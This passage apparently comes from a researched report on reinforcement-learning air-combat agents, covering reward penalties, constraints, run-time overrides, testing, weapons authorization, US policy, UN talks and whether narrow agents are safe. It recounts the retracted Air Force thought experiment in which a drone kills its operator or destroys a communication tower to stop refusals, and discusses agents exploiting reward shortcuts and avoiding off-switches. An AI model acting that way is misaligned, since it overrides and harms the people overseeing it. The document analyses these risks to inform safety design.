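Turkish Aerospace used penalties to train an agent that keeps a jet trainer from hitting the ground. Sevgili, Cilan and colleagues (2026), in *An Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Reinforcement Learning*, set the penalty for a crash at 250 points, equal to the most the agent could earn by flying perfectly. At that level, a maneuver that adds a 1 percent risk of crashing lowers the agent's score by only 2.5 points on average. The team reduced the incentive to take such risks by rewarding level flight only when the path ahead was clear. It also set the penalty for pushing beyond −2 g as high as the penalty for a crash. The company's experts liked the results, but the paper gives no crash rate.

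Penalties can keep an aircraft within set limits in the conditions that designers test. *Learning-Based Multi-Stage Strategy for a Fixed-Wing Aircraft to Evade a Missile* (2025) used reward terms to keep a simulated aircraft's roll, pitch and speed within set ranges, and under one of its policies the aircraft never left those ranges in validation.

Lockheed Martin's agent PHANG-MAN seems to have picked up a distance limit that nobody intended. For shots from closer than 1,950 feet, Pope and colleagues multiplied the reward by

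$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(d-1000)/50}}$$

where $d$ is the distance in feet. This factor is 50 percent at 1,000 feet, 12 percent at 900 and 2 percent at 800. The corresponding factor for being in the opponent's sights was still about 95 percent at 500 feet. Inside 800 feet, the agent therefore had a lot to lose by staying nose to nose and almost nothing to gain, and that is where it broke off its attacks in the final against Falco. The team suspected the extra health its aircraft had in training, but the fading reward looks like at least as good an explanation.

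The best-known story about a military agent and its penalties is a thought experiment. In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told it at a conference as if it had happened in a simulation. A drone earned points for destroying missile sites, but its operator sometimes refused permission. In the account that Verdict quotes, the drone killed the operator because it "got its points by killing that threat". *US Air Force denies AI drone attacked operator in test* adds that, in the story, the drone was then trained not to kill the operator and destroyed the communication tower instead. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* reports Hamilton's correction that he "mis-spoke" and that the Air Force had never run such an experiment.

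The story is therefore not evidence of what real drones do. It does illustrate a weakness of penalties, since each one blocks only one way to earn the points. Giving points only for targets the operator has approved would be a better fix, because the drone would then gain nothing by cutting the link. The story also assumes an agent that can attack people and towers in training and learn that this stops the refusals, whereas Falco had only its flight controls and one opponent.

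### A constraint limits the average

Designers who don't want to guess the right penalty can set a limit on the violations instead. In the standard form, as *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives it, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

$J$ is the expected total reward and $J_C$ is the expected total cost, both usually with later steps discounted. In the example, the cost is the number of seconds spent inside 500 feet, and $d$ is the number the designers allow per fight.

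The training software then finds the penalty by itself. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes a common method that adjusts the penalty $\lambda$ after each round of training:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \alpha\,(J_C - d)$$

Suppose the designers allow 0.05 seconds per fight, the step size $\alpha$ is 0.1, and the agent takes its half-second shortcut in every fight. The penalty rises by 0.045 per round and passes 0.4 after nine rounds, when the shortcut is no longer worth taking. If the agent then gives it up completely, the penalty slowly falls until the shortcut is worth taking again.

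This solves the problem of choosing a penalty, but the constraint applies only to the average. An agent that crosses the line for half a second in one fight out of ten averages exactly 0.05 seconds per fight, so it satisfies the constraint while breaking the rule in 10 percent of its fights. If every shortcut is worth the same, this is even the best solution, because an agent that crossed less often would earn fewer points than the constraint allows.

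The designers could set $d$ to zero to rule out any crossing, but the training software can estimate the cost only from the fights it simulates. A new opponent, or a real jet that takes longer to slow down than the simulated one, can still bring the agent inside 500 feet.

### A separate system can override the agent

Run-time assurance checks the agent's commands in flight and changes them if they would break a limit. In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network*, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) planned such a system for a hypothetical test in which a learned autopilot joins a crewed jet in formation. They distinguish three designs. A filter makes small changes to the agent's command. A switching system flies a prepared escape maneuver and then gives control back, while a latched system keeps control until the aircraft meets set conditions. As a second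 layer, they also kept the test jet's own safety trips, which turn the agent off.

The system has to act before the jet reaches 500 feet, because Hobbs and colleagues point out that a jet at the minimum distance may already be closing too fast to avoid a collision. If an agent is chasing an opponent, closing at $v$ feet per second, and can reduce that speed by $a$ feet per second each second, it needs a distance of at least

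$$500 + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

With $a = 32$ feet per second squared, the agent must start braking at about 656 feet if it is closing at 100 feet per second, and at 1,125 feet if it is closing at 200. This system always prevents the agent from taking its half-second shortcut, regardless of how many points the shortcut would earn.

The formula assumes that the opponent holds its speed. In a dogfight, the opponent may brake hard to make a pursuer fly past, and the calculated distance is then too short. The designers have to decide how hard an opponent might brake, and a more cautious assumption keeps the agent farther from a good firing position.

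#### The precedent in today's fighters

Fighters already carry an automatic system that overrides human pilots, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). It compares the jet's path with a digital terrain map, and if it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. Air Combat Command requires the system to prevent ground collisions and to activate only when necessary, and the Air Force Research Laboratory describes the recovery as starting "at the last instant". If the system repeatedly took control without good reason, pilots would presumably want to switch it off.

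Flying a controllable aircraft into the ground accounts for 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber (2024) in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) can prevent 98 percent of these accidents. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with 12 saves and 13 surviving pilots. The system doesn't depend on why a pilot is flying at the ground, so the same idea should work for a neural network that nobody fully understands.

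Avoiding another aircraft is harder than avoiding the ground, because the other aircraft maneuvers and dogfighters get close to each other on purpose. The laboratory has developed an air-to-air version, Auto ACAS, and a combined system. But Hobbs and colleagues report that when the Test Pilot School tested an automatic formation controller in 2015, Auto ACAS only recorded when it would have acted, and the human safety pilot was mainly responsible for avoiding a collision.

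#### Results from fast jets

The X-62A flew a newer kind of run-time assurance in September 2024. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a system called Guardrails, which constantly predicts what would happen if the jet began a level 180-degree turn. As long as that turn would keep the jet within its limits, there is still a way out. The system blends the pilot's command $k_d$ with the command for the turn, $k_b$:

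$$k = (1-\lambda)\,k_d + \lambda\,k_b, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,\,h)}$$

The margin $h$ measures how far the jet is from the point where it can no longer escape, and $\beta$ sets how late the system intervenes. Far from the limits, $\lambda$ is almost zero and the pilot has full control. At the limits, $\lambda$ reaches 1 and the system flies the turn.

A human pilot flew all 14 test points and deliberately tried to break the limits, so no flight has yet shown that the system can restrain an AI agent. In one test the pilot tried to climb above 22,700 feet and then to descend below 18,700. Singletary and colleagues report that the jet stayed within every altitude limit and boundary. It exceeded the g-limits by fractions of a g, because the system capped only the commanded g, which the jet briefly overshot. The jet also bobbed up and down near the altitude limits when the pilot pushed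 against them. The system had no limit yet for avoiding collisions with other aircraft, which is the limit that matters most in a dogfight.

A small overshoot matters more if an agent spends a lot of time at the limit. *Safe Receding-Horizon Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Using Constrained Approximate Dynamic Programming* (2026) compared filters that change each command as little as possible with a controller that applies the limits throughout its plan. In simulation, the filters let the aircraft fly at the limit for part of the maneuver, which makes violations more likely, while the controller kept a margin. The agent in the example gains by getting close, so a minimal filter would probably leave it at 500 feet, where any error in the filter's model would put it too close.

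In *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, Beirami and Islam (2026) tested an agent that controlled only the throttle of a simulated F-16 and had to hold a set airspeed near the end of each run. They tested it alone, with a simple filter that limited how quickly the throttle could change, and with a shield that predicted the airspeed and allowed for errors in its prediction. The table gives the share of runs that broke the rule, out of 20 per cell.

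| Conditions | Agent alone | Simple filter | Predictive shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mild disturbance | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Moderate disturbance | 10% | 5% | 0% |
| Strong disturbance | 40% | 25% | 5% |

The rule also became stricter as the disturbances grew, so the rows aren't directly comparable. In the last row, the predictive shield broke the rule once in 20 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 25 percent. Under normal conditions, the agent took 6.3 seconds to settle at a new airspeed with the shield and 2.3 seconds without it. The simulation held the aircraft straight and level, so the results are weak evidence about dogfights, but they show that an override can greatly reduce violations without eliminating them.

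An override can also do little good when the agent's information is bad. Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, simulated small drones that had to stay 100 meters apart with unreliable satellite navigation. They calculated the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with the faulty data. Using this estimate to override the agent's actions barely improved safety, but near-collisions fell by 90 percent when the agent received the estimate and chose its own response. Zongo and Wei conclude that the agent's learned responses were better than their hand-designed rule. But an agent that only receives a more cautious estimate can still break the limit, so a fighter would probably need an override as well.

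Developers can also train agents with the safety filter that can override them. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (2025) found that agents trained with a safety filter did better on every measure than agents trained without one. An agent trained without the filter may learn tactics that depend on a shortcut the filter will block in flight.

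### Testing, and differences of one part in a million

With the fourth method, developers look for violations, change the training and test again. This can catch problems that nobody thought to penalize. *RL-STPA* (2026) formalizes the process as a loop that ends when the remaining dangers are low enough for the mission. Shield AI followed a similar process when pilots complained that its agent rushed its gun attacks.

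Rare violations are easy to miss, though. An agent that takes the shortcut in one fight out of 200 has a 61 percent chance of completing 100 test fights without taking it. After $n$ fights with no violations, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on the true rate is about $3/n$, so an agent with 300 clean fights could still break the rule in one fight out of 100. Retraining produces a different policy, and the earlier results are only weak evidence of how it will behave. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that conventional verification of an autonomous control system may require hundreds of billions of hours of testing.

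Even an unchanged policy can fly differently on another computer. Pope and colleagues saw differences of one part in a million between graphics processors, even when the software containers were identical. The processors probably rounded numbers differently, though the team had not confirmed this. Each difference slightly changed the aircraft's path and therefore the network's next input. A difference that doubled every second would grow about a millionfold in 20 seconds, enough to turn a win into a loss.

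The team trained its policies with the simulator's state values truncated to six decimals and the agent's control values to two. If one processor outputs 0.4312345 and another outputs 0.4312351, both values become 0.43. But 0.4299998 and 0.4300004 become 0.42 and 0.43, which makes the difference thousands of times larger. If outputs are spread evenly and differ by a full millionth, this happens to about one in 10,000 of them. An agent that sets four controls fifty times a second would produce such a mismatch about once every 50 seconds. Truncation should therefore keep most short fights identical across processors, but it can't guarantee this for all of them.

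For certification, a test result applies to the whole system, including the processor and the rounding. Testers should use the hardware that will fly, and repeat at least some of the tests if it changes. The finding doesn't show that the agent was better on one processor than another, because some losses may also have turned into wins. It does make passing one scenario once weak evidence. Wind and sensor errors will disturb a real jet by far more than one part in a million, so testers need to vary each scenario many times and measure how often the agent breaks the rule.

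### Limits that instruments can't measure

All four methods need something to measure, such as distance, altitude or g-force. Pilots care about the danger of a collision, and a distance limit only approximates that. Two jets 600 feet apart may be quite safe if they are flying side by side at the same speed, but if they are flying straight at each other at a combined 1,600 feet per second, they have less than 0.4 seconds before they collide. Both situations obey the 500-foot rule. Designers can add a limit on closing speed, but somebody has to notice that the distance limit wasn't enough.

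Better instruments wouldn't settle how much risk is acceptable. A simulator can estimate, for example, that a head-on attack destroys the agent's own aircraft 20 percent of the time. Whether that is too often depends on what the aircraft is worth, whether anyone is on board and what happens if the enemy gets away. People have to decide, and their answer may change from one mission to the next. Developers can then put the chosen limit into a reward or a constraint, but an agent that stays within that limit will still do the wrong thing if the limit is wrong.

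An agent can stay within every limit and still surprise the people on board. The X-62A's odd left turn during the missile tests may have been an example. Valpiani, the test school's former commandant, says in a DARPA article that "many hard questions remain" about the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI. In the Air Force's VENOM program, which is converting more F-16s for AI testing, pilots stay in the cockpit to monitor the agents.

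## Have such agents been given weapons, and who decides when they fire?

None of the best-documented tests so far has combined a learned air-combat agent with a live weapon. Learned agents have flown real fighters in mock combat, and in separate projects, uncrewed jets have shot down target drones with real missiles. A person authorized the live shot that has the fullest public account. It is less clear whether people could still authorize each shot in fights as fast as those in the AlphaDogfight Trials.

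### F-16s that an agent can fly

Only one X-62A exists, which limits testing. Under the VENOM program, DARPA and the Air Force are therefore converting ordinary F-16s so that agents can fly them. *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the first converted jet flew two years after the work began. According to *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026), pilots began check flights at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida in June 2026. An agent took control in the air about a month later.

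The conversion kit automates the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software (DARPA, 2026). The pilot flips a switch to hand control to the agent or take it back. DARPA calls this "human-on-the-loop" testing, meaning a person supervises and can intervene but doesn't have to approve each action. DARPA doesn't say how the developers trained the agent, so it may or may not be a learned policy like Falco's. DARPA also doesn't mention any weapons.

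Software now "routinely" flies mock dogfights, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*. DARPA's next program, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, will involve several aircraft at once and deal with combat beyond visual range, in which pilots use radar and missiles against aircraft they can't see. The tests are expected to grow from single jets to groups over 12 to 24 months, according to Shephard's *US pushes AI-controlled F-16s towards multi-aircraft autonomous combat*.

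### Real missiles and uncrewed jets

Saab, the Swedish aircraft maker, and Helsing, a German defense company, had already flown a learned agent in mock combat beyond visual range in 2025. Helsing's agent, Centaur, controlled a Gripen E fighter on three flights between May 28 and June 3, the last against a real Gripen D. Centaur maneuvered the jet and told the pilot on board when to fire, but nobody launched a real missile. The pilot could have refused any shot, though a pilot who fires on every cue adds little judgment.

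The US Air Force is developing collaborative combat aircraft, which are uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. The first two designs, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, began flying in August and October 2025. By February 2026, the YFQ-42A had flown with mission software from RTX, and the YFQ-44A had flown with mission software from Shield AI and carried an inert missile. It isn't clear how much of this software is learned. Air Force officials have said that a person will decide whether to use lethal force.

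Two other uncrewed jets fired real missiles in late 2025. In November, the Kizilelma, made by the Turkish company Baykar, shot down a jet-powered target with a Gökdoğan missile. In December, Boeing's MQ-28, developed with the Royal Australian Air Force, destroyed a target drone with an AIM-120. A crewed F/A-18F tracked the target and shared the tracking data with the MQ-28. An operator aboard an E-7A Wedgetail oversaw the MQ-28 and authorized the attack.

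| Aircraft | Did a learned policy fly it? | Weapons | Who authorized the shot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| VENOM F-16, from July 2026 | Not stated | None mentioned | No shot reported |
| Gripen E with Centaur, 2025 | Yes | No live weapons | The pilot on board, after a cue from the agent |
| US collaborative combat aircraft, to February 2026 | Unclear | Inert missile, carried but not fired | No shot |
| MQ-28, December 2025 | None reported | Real missile | An operator in another aircraft |
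| Kizilelma, November 2025 | None reported | Real missile | Not stated, but probably the ground crew |

The two missile tests showed that an uncrewed jet can fire a missile and hit an aircraft. They gave little evidence of how well a learned agent would choose when to shoot, because a target drone in a planned test isn't flown to win. But learned agents that can fly air combat and uncrewed jets that can fire missiles now both exist, so the remaining obstacles to combining them are probably testing, trust and policy more than hardware.

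After his flight in the X-62A, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall said he would trust the AI to decide whether to launch weapons, as Copp reported at the time. Kendall added that people would always oversee the use of weapons.

Smaller armed drones may have gone further than any fighter toward attacking on their own. According to activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), drones that can strike targets independently have already been used in a few conflict zones. Such drones mostly need to recognize a target and fly into it, a different skill from the one Falco learned.

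### Choosing a target, authorizing the attack and aiming

"Deciding to fire" can mean three things. Somebody or something has to choose which aircraft to attack. Somebody has to judge that the law and the mission's orders allow the attack, and authorize it. And the gun has to be pointing at the target when it fires.

Suppose an agent controls one of two jets approaching head-on at a combined 1,600 feet per second. The jets take about 17 seconds to go from five nautical miles apart to 3,000 feet, the maximum range of the gun in the trials. A supervisor who already has a reliable identification can choose the target and authorize the attack in that time. The opponent is then in range for less than 1.6 seconds before the jets are 500 feet apart. A person cannot aim as precisely as the agent in that time, and probably cannot usefully approve the shot either.

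Under the trials' damage formula, an agent with perfect aim does the following damage in the first $t$ seconds of a pass at closing speed $v$:

$$\text{damage} = \frac{v\,t^2}{5000}$$

At 1,600 feet per second, the target loses 0.32 of its health in the first second and 0.72 within 1.5 seconds, out of 0.78 for the whole pass. If the supervisor notices a mistake just as the agent starts to fire and takes one second to press the stop button, the target loses about a third of its health before the firing stops. If a slow data link adds another half second, the button is almost useless. A real F-16's cannon fires about 100 shells per second, which can't be recalled once fired.

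If a person had to approve each shot, an agent that waited one second for permission could still do 0.46 damage, because most of the damage comes late in the pass. But in one second a person can only confirm what the display already shows, so such quick approval would satisfy a rule without adding much human judgment.

A supervisor can still call off the attack between passes. At about 545 miles per hour, a jet needs around nine seconds to turn back toward its opponent, even at 9 G. That is enough time to stop the next pass if the supervisor can follow what is happening and the first pass hasn't already destroyed the target.

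A supervisor who tells the agent to attack an enemy fighter may not have expected or agreed to a head-on pass that ends within 100 feet of it, but the approval covers that tactic too. Pilots already let software steer homing missiles, but they expect to lose the missile. They usually want the jet back, and it may have people on board. An authorization could therefore include conditions, such as a ban on gun attacks from the front, which the agent's other safety systems would have to enforce.

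Combat beyond visual range gives people more time to review a missile shot before the agent takes it. Two jets that close at 1,760 feet per second take 69 seconds to go from 40 nautical miles apart to 20. Identification is harder, though, because nobody can see the other aircraft. A person who supervises several jets also has less time for each one. If four jets ask for permission at once and each request takes 15 seconds to review, the last one waits a minute, and its opponent is then 17 nautical miles closer. A pilot who commands a team may have to approve attacks in groups or trust the software to sort them.

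### What US policy requires

The main US policy on such weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. That version, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, defined an autonomous weapon system as one that, after somebody has switched it on, can pick its own targets and attack them "without further intervention". The 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, keeps essentially the same definition. A weapon counts as autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself, even if a person can override it. It counts as semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets that an operator has selected.

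An agent like Falco could fall into either category. If a pilot picks out an enemy jet and tells the agent to attack it, the aircraft is semi-autonomous, however strange the agent's tactics are. The definition allows software to handle the "timing of when to fire". If the pilot instead sends the agent to patrol an area and attack any enemy aircraft it finds, the aircraft is autonomous.

Senior officials must generally review and approve autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before the military fields them. Semi-autonomous weapons and some defensive systems that a person supervises are exempt from this review, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it when there is an urgent military need.

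The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. The appropriate level can depend on the weapon and the situation. In a dogfight, it could mean that a person chooses the opponent and leaves the aiming to the agent. The people who authorize or operate these weapons must also use appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*).

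The policy is mainly meant to prevent unintended engagements, in which a weapon attacks the wrong target, and a near-collision with the right target doesn't count as one. But both kinds of weapon must go through realistic testing to show that they "function as anticipated" against an enemy who adapts, so a tactic that surprises the testers would be a reason to stop and look more closely. The military must also retest a system if machine learning changes how it behaves, which would be a heavy burden for a program like the X-62A's, where engineers sometimes updated an agent within hours.

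These rules may already have changed. On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive. President Trump set a deadline of early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. It isn't clear from public reporting whether the Pentagon has issued the new version, so the 2023 text is the latest confirmed one.

A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth with concerns about the risks of a rapid update. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce those risks if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment.

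Tan (July 2026) pointed out in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the military fields some weapons as semi-autonomous even though they could operate fully autonomously. Only policy requires an operator to choose these weapons' targets, so a new directive or order could remove the human decision without any change to the hardware.

The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to use such weapons. Hegseth proposed it in the fall of 2026, and an internal memo set near-term deadlines for the work two months later, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

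### The UN talks in Geneva

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed one for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 128-country agreement that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single country can block any new rule.

The convention's review conference opened in Geneva on November 16, 2026, and ran past its deadline, ending early on November 21. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to start by the end of the year. Before the meeting, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting those negotiations. According to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), around 100 countries supported legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed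 them.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft text weakened over the last two days. The original proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, some countries wanted to replace "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". On Friday the protocol became an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 both were gone, and the members agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus.

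Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so his account isn't neutral. But the conference's president, Julien Thoni, confirmed in AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate". Løvold blames Russia and the United States equally in his headline, although the last-minute objections he describes came from Russia, whose head of delegation reportedly lacked Moscow's permission to agree to any negotiations.

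The members now have two years to work on a text, and they haven't decided whether it will be binding. Thoni said it should separate the weapons that international law forbids from those that countries can regulate. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but admitted that the glass was either half full or half empty. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

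This outcome does not restrict air-combat agents today. Any country can also block a binding text in 2028, as Russia did in 2026. Løvold argues that countries that are serious about a treaty will have to write one elsewhere, as others did for landmines and cluster munitions. A majority could write one without Russia's consent, but the countries most likely to build combat agents could refuse to sign it.

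### Limits, existing law and speed

The Red Cross wants binding rules on autonomous weapons. In 2021 it recommended prohibiting those designed or used to attack people directly, and those whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It recommended limits on the rest, including on their targets, where and how long they operate, and how people supervise them.

An agent that only fights military aircraft would probably not break the first prohibition, since its target is the aircraft, even with a pilot inside. The second is harder to apply. A regulator could see Falco's head-on attack as unpredictable because nobody programmed it, though anyone who had watched a few fights could have predicted what Falco would do next. The attack's effects were also simple, since Falco either shot the other aircraft or didn't. A rule about unpredictable effects would matter more if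 the agent could choose among several aircraft, or if the fight took place over a city where wreckage could fall on people.

The United States argues that existing law covers these weapons. Commanders must distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions, whatever technology they use. The US has also argued in Geneva that more precise weapons can reduce civilian casualties. The US position is easier to defend for dogfights, because the legal questions mostly concern the target's identity, which a person can often settle before the fight starts. But commanders can meet these duties only if they know roughly what the agent will do, and existing law doesn't specify how much testing that requires.

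Supporters of letting machines decide when to fire argue that a force that waits for people will lose to one that doesn't. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, asked how the US would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" whose decisions are bad but faster. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team behind the original US policy on autonomous weapons, quotes Work's question in an interview with the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours. Scharre expects strong pressure to take people out of some decisions.

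Armed forces have accepted this argument for decades in one area, defense against incoming missiles. US Navy warships have an automated mode that can shoot missiles down when people would be too slow, although Scharre notes such systems have rarely operated this way in combat. Even in this area, American Patriot air-defense batteries were involved in several friendly-fire incidents in 2003.

An agent has to aim by itself in a head-on pass because the pass lasts less than two seconds, but a person has much longer to choose the target. A stronger argument than speed for letting the agent choose is that an enemy may jam the data link. The agent would then have to break off or decide alone, and if it always broke off, the enemy could win easily by jamming the link. A compromise is to let the agent finish a fight that a person has authorized but not start a new one. This would lose some opportunities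 but keep the choice of target with people.

### Could automated forces escalate faster than people can react?

Scharre worries more about what happens when both sides automate. In financial markets, trading programs react to each other within milliseconds, and prices have sometimes collapsed before anyone understood why. Scharre asks whether armed forces could have a "flash war", in which automated systems respond to each other and escalate faster than people can control. Stock exchanges can halt trading when prices move too sharply, but a war has no equivalent authority that can pause the fighting.

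He doesn't expect this soon. He describes warfare becoming more automated over several decades, from missile defense to swarms of thousands of drones on both sides. People would then be like coaches on the sidelines, able to change the general plan but not intervene in each play. One danger is that tests can't show how one side's systems will interact with the enemy's, because nobody can test against software the enemy keeps secret.

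Scharre also thinks people handle vague orders better. A commander can tell a pilot to use force in self-defense but not to start a war, and trust the pilot to work out what that means. An agent trained only to win dogfights has no concept of starting a war, so it would treat a nervous patrol near a border like an enemy attack unless somebody outside the agent told it not to engage.

Scharre's best-known example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in 1983 when a warning system reported five American nuclear missiles. Petrov knew the system was new and thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. Ground radars detected nothing, and he reported a malfunction. Scharre argues that an automated system would have done whatever it was programmed to do. The interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, replied that today's language models can take context into account and be trained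 to be cautious. That is a reasonable objection to comparing all future AI with a simple alarm, but it doesn't apply to an agent like Falco, whose only information was the state of two aircraft.

There are other reasons to doubt that a flash war is likely. Armed forces tend to be conservative about new ways of fighting, and Scharre says US officers strongly believe people should stay "in the loop", although that isn't official policy. Faster decisions don't help if they are bad, and he thinks using a technology well matters more than having it first. He also sees a case for some automation in nuclear warning systems, because better and earlier information could give leaders more time to decide.

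Distance also slows escalation. A trading program can send thousands of orders in a second, but a jet flying at 600 miles per hour takes more than 11 minutes to cover 100 nautical miles. A clash between two patrols could be over before any commander hears about it, but reinforcements from distant bases need time to arrive. That delay offers less protection if both sides already have many armed drones in the air, close to each other.

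A simple model shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose that one clash sets off an average of $r$ more clashes ten seconds later, each of those sets off another $r$, and so on. After $k$ rounds, the total number of clashes is

$$1 + r + r^2 + \dots + r^k$$

If $r$ is 2, there are 127 clashes when people stop the fighting after a minute and seven when they stop it after 20 seconds. If $r$ is one half, the total never reaches two, even if nobody intervenes. Human reaction time therefore matters a great deal only when each clash tends to cause more than one other.

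Commanders can influence $r$ before any shooting starts. They could authorize an agent to attack only one particular aircraft, or forbid jets from joining a fight between others without a new order. Such limits would work as a partial circuit breaker without requiring anyone to react in seconds. However, $r$ also depends on the enemy's rules, and a side that fears losing the first minute of a war has a reason to loosen its own. Scharre likes the idea of a speed limit on warfare but doesn't know how anyone would enforce it.

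## Does being narrow make a superhuman combat agent safe?

Being narrow removes only some of the risks of a superhuman combat agent. An agent that has only learned to dogfight can't deceive its commanders or gather resources for a larger plan, but it can still collide with another aircraft or shoot down the wrong one.

The physicist Aguirre (2025) makes a careful case for preferring narrow systems in *Keep the Future Human*. He wants governments to stop companies from building AI that is autonomous, general and smarter than humans, at least until someone can show that it is controllable. He wants the companies to build powerful tools instead.

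### Aguirre's three properties

Aguirre describes AI systems by their autonomy (how independently they act), their generality (the range of tasks they can do) and their intelligence (how well they do them). He thinks the most acute risks come from systems high in all three. Such systems could replace people outright, and people might be unable to stop them from pursuing their own goals.

He considers systems least problematic when they have only one of the properties to a high degree. His examples are a bot that bids in auctions, a small language model and the Go program AlphaGo, which he describes as capable but narrow and very controllable. He writes that systems with two of the properties have "wider application but higher risk and will require major efforts to manage".

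Under Aguirre's legal proposals, the developer of a system with all three properties would face strict liability, which means paying for any harm the system does, even if the developer was careful. A developer who showed that a system was weak, narrow or passive would pay only for harm caused by the developer's own carelessness. Aguirre gives the example of a self-driving car, which is autonomous but narrow, so it would stay under existing car regulation without the extra liability.

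Aguirre's safety rules are tougher. A developer would have to register any system strong in two of the properties. Before anyone could use it, independent auditors would have to test it, and national authorities would have to approve a safety case, a documented argument that the risk of major harm is below a set level.

He says much less about weapons. He lists an arms race in AI-powered weapons and command systems among the effects of general AI, and writes that AI built into weapons must be "trustworthy and secure, which current AI simply is not". In a footnote closer to the case of a combat agent, he suggests that some especially risky uses should get more scrutiny whatever the system's general capability. His example is an expert virology AI, even a narrow and passive one.

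### From "less dangerous" to "safe"

Somebody who wanted to use Aguirre's criterion to show that a dogfighting agent is safe would have to argue roughly like this:

1. The most acute risks come from systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent.
2. A dogfighting agent is autonomous and superhuman at its task, but it isn't general.
3. So the agent doesn't pose the most acute risks.
4. A system that doesn't pose the most acute risks is safe.
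5. So the agent is safe.

The argument fails at the fourth step, which Aguirre rejects. He writes that tools are neither inherently safe nor inherently unsafe, and compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger. A chainsaw has no plans, but it can still seriously injure someone. Being less dangerous than the worst imaginable AI is also a very low standard for a weapon.

The second step is mostly right, though the agent's autonomy depends on what it controls. Aguirre calls a system strongly autonomous if it can take complex actions that matter in the real world with little human supervision, or if somebody could easily make it do so. In the AlphaDogfight Trials, Falco's actions only changed numbers in a simulator, much like AlphaGo's moves on a board. The agents on the X-62A flew a real jet, so they are closer to self-driving cars.

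Aguirre's test of intelligence is whether a system matches human experts at the tasks it does best. Falco matched them in the simulator. The X-62A agents probably did too, if Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall was right to call their fights with an experienced pilot roughly even. None of these agents was general. Falco had learned to fight one opponent at a time with a gun, and would have needed retraining for almost anything else.

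### What a dogfighting agent can't do

Aguirre expects highly competent agents to seek power, because resources, influence and protection from being switched off are useful for almost any goal. But an agent can learn to seek these things only if its training lets it pursue them and benefit from them, and a dogfighting agent's training doesn't allow that.

In the trials, an agent could only move the flight controls and the throttle. It couldn't send messages, so it couldn't persuade anyone. The only resources it could acquire were height and speed, and it learned to manage both.

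Training also did not reward the agent for planning beyond the fight. Lockheed Martin's agent discounted later rewards so heavily that its fastest policies gave almost no weight to rewards ten seconds away.

The off switch is a slightly harder case. If developers end a training fight whenever the agent trips a safety limit, the agent will learn to avoid tripping it. In a dogfight, it does that by staying within the limit, which is what the developers want. An agent that could edit its own software or talk to its operator would have other ways to avoid tripping it.

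Being narrow gives the agent an advantage over general systems. Nobody has to trust its values to know that it won't lie to its operator, because its inputs and outputs rule that out. Aguirre makes a similar point about chess programs, which make moves no human could predict but won't do anything except play chess.

### What it can still do

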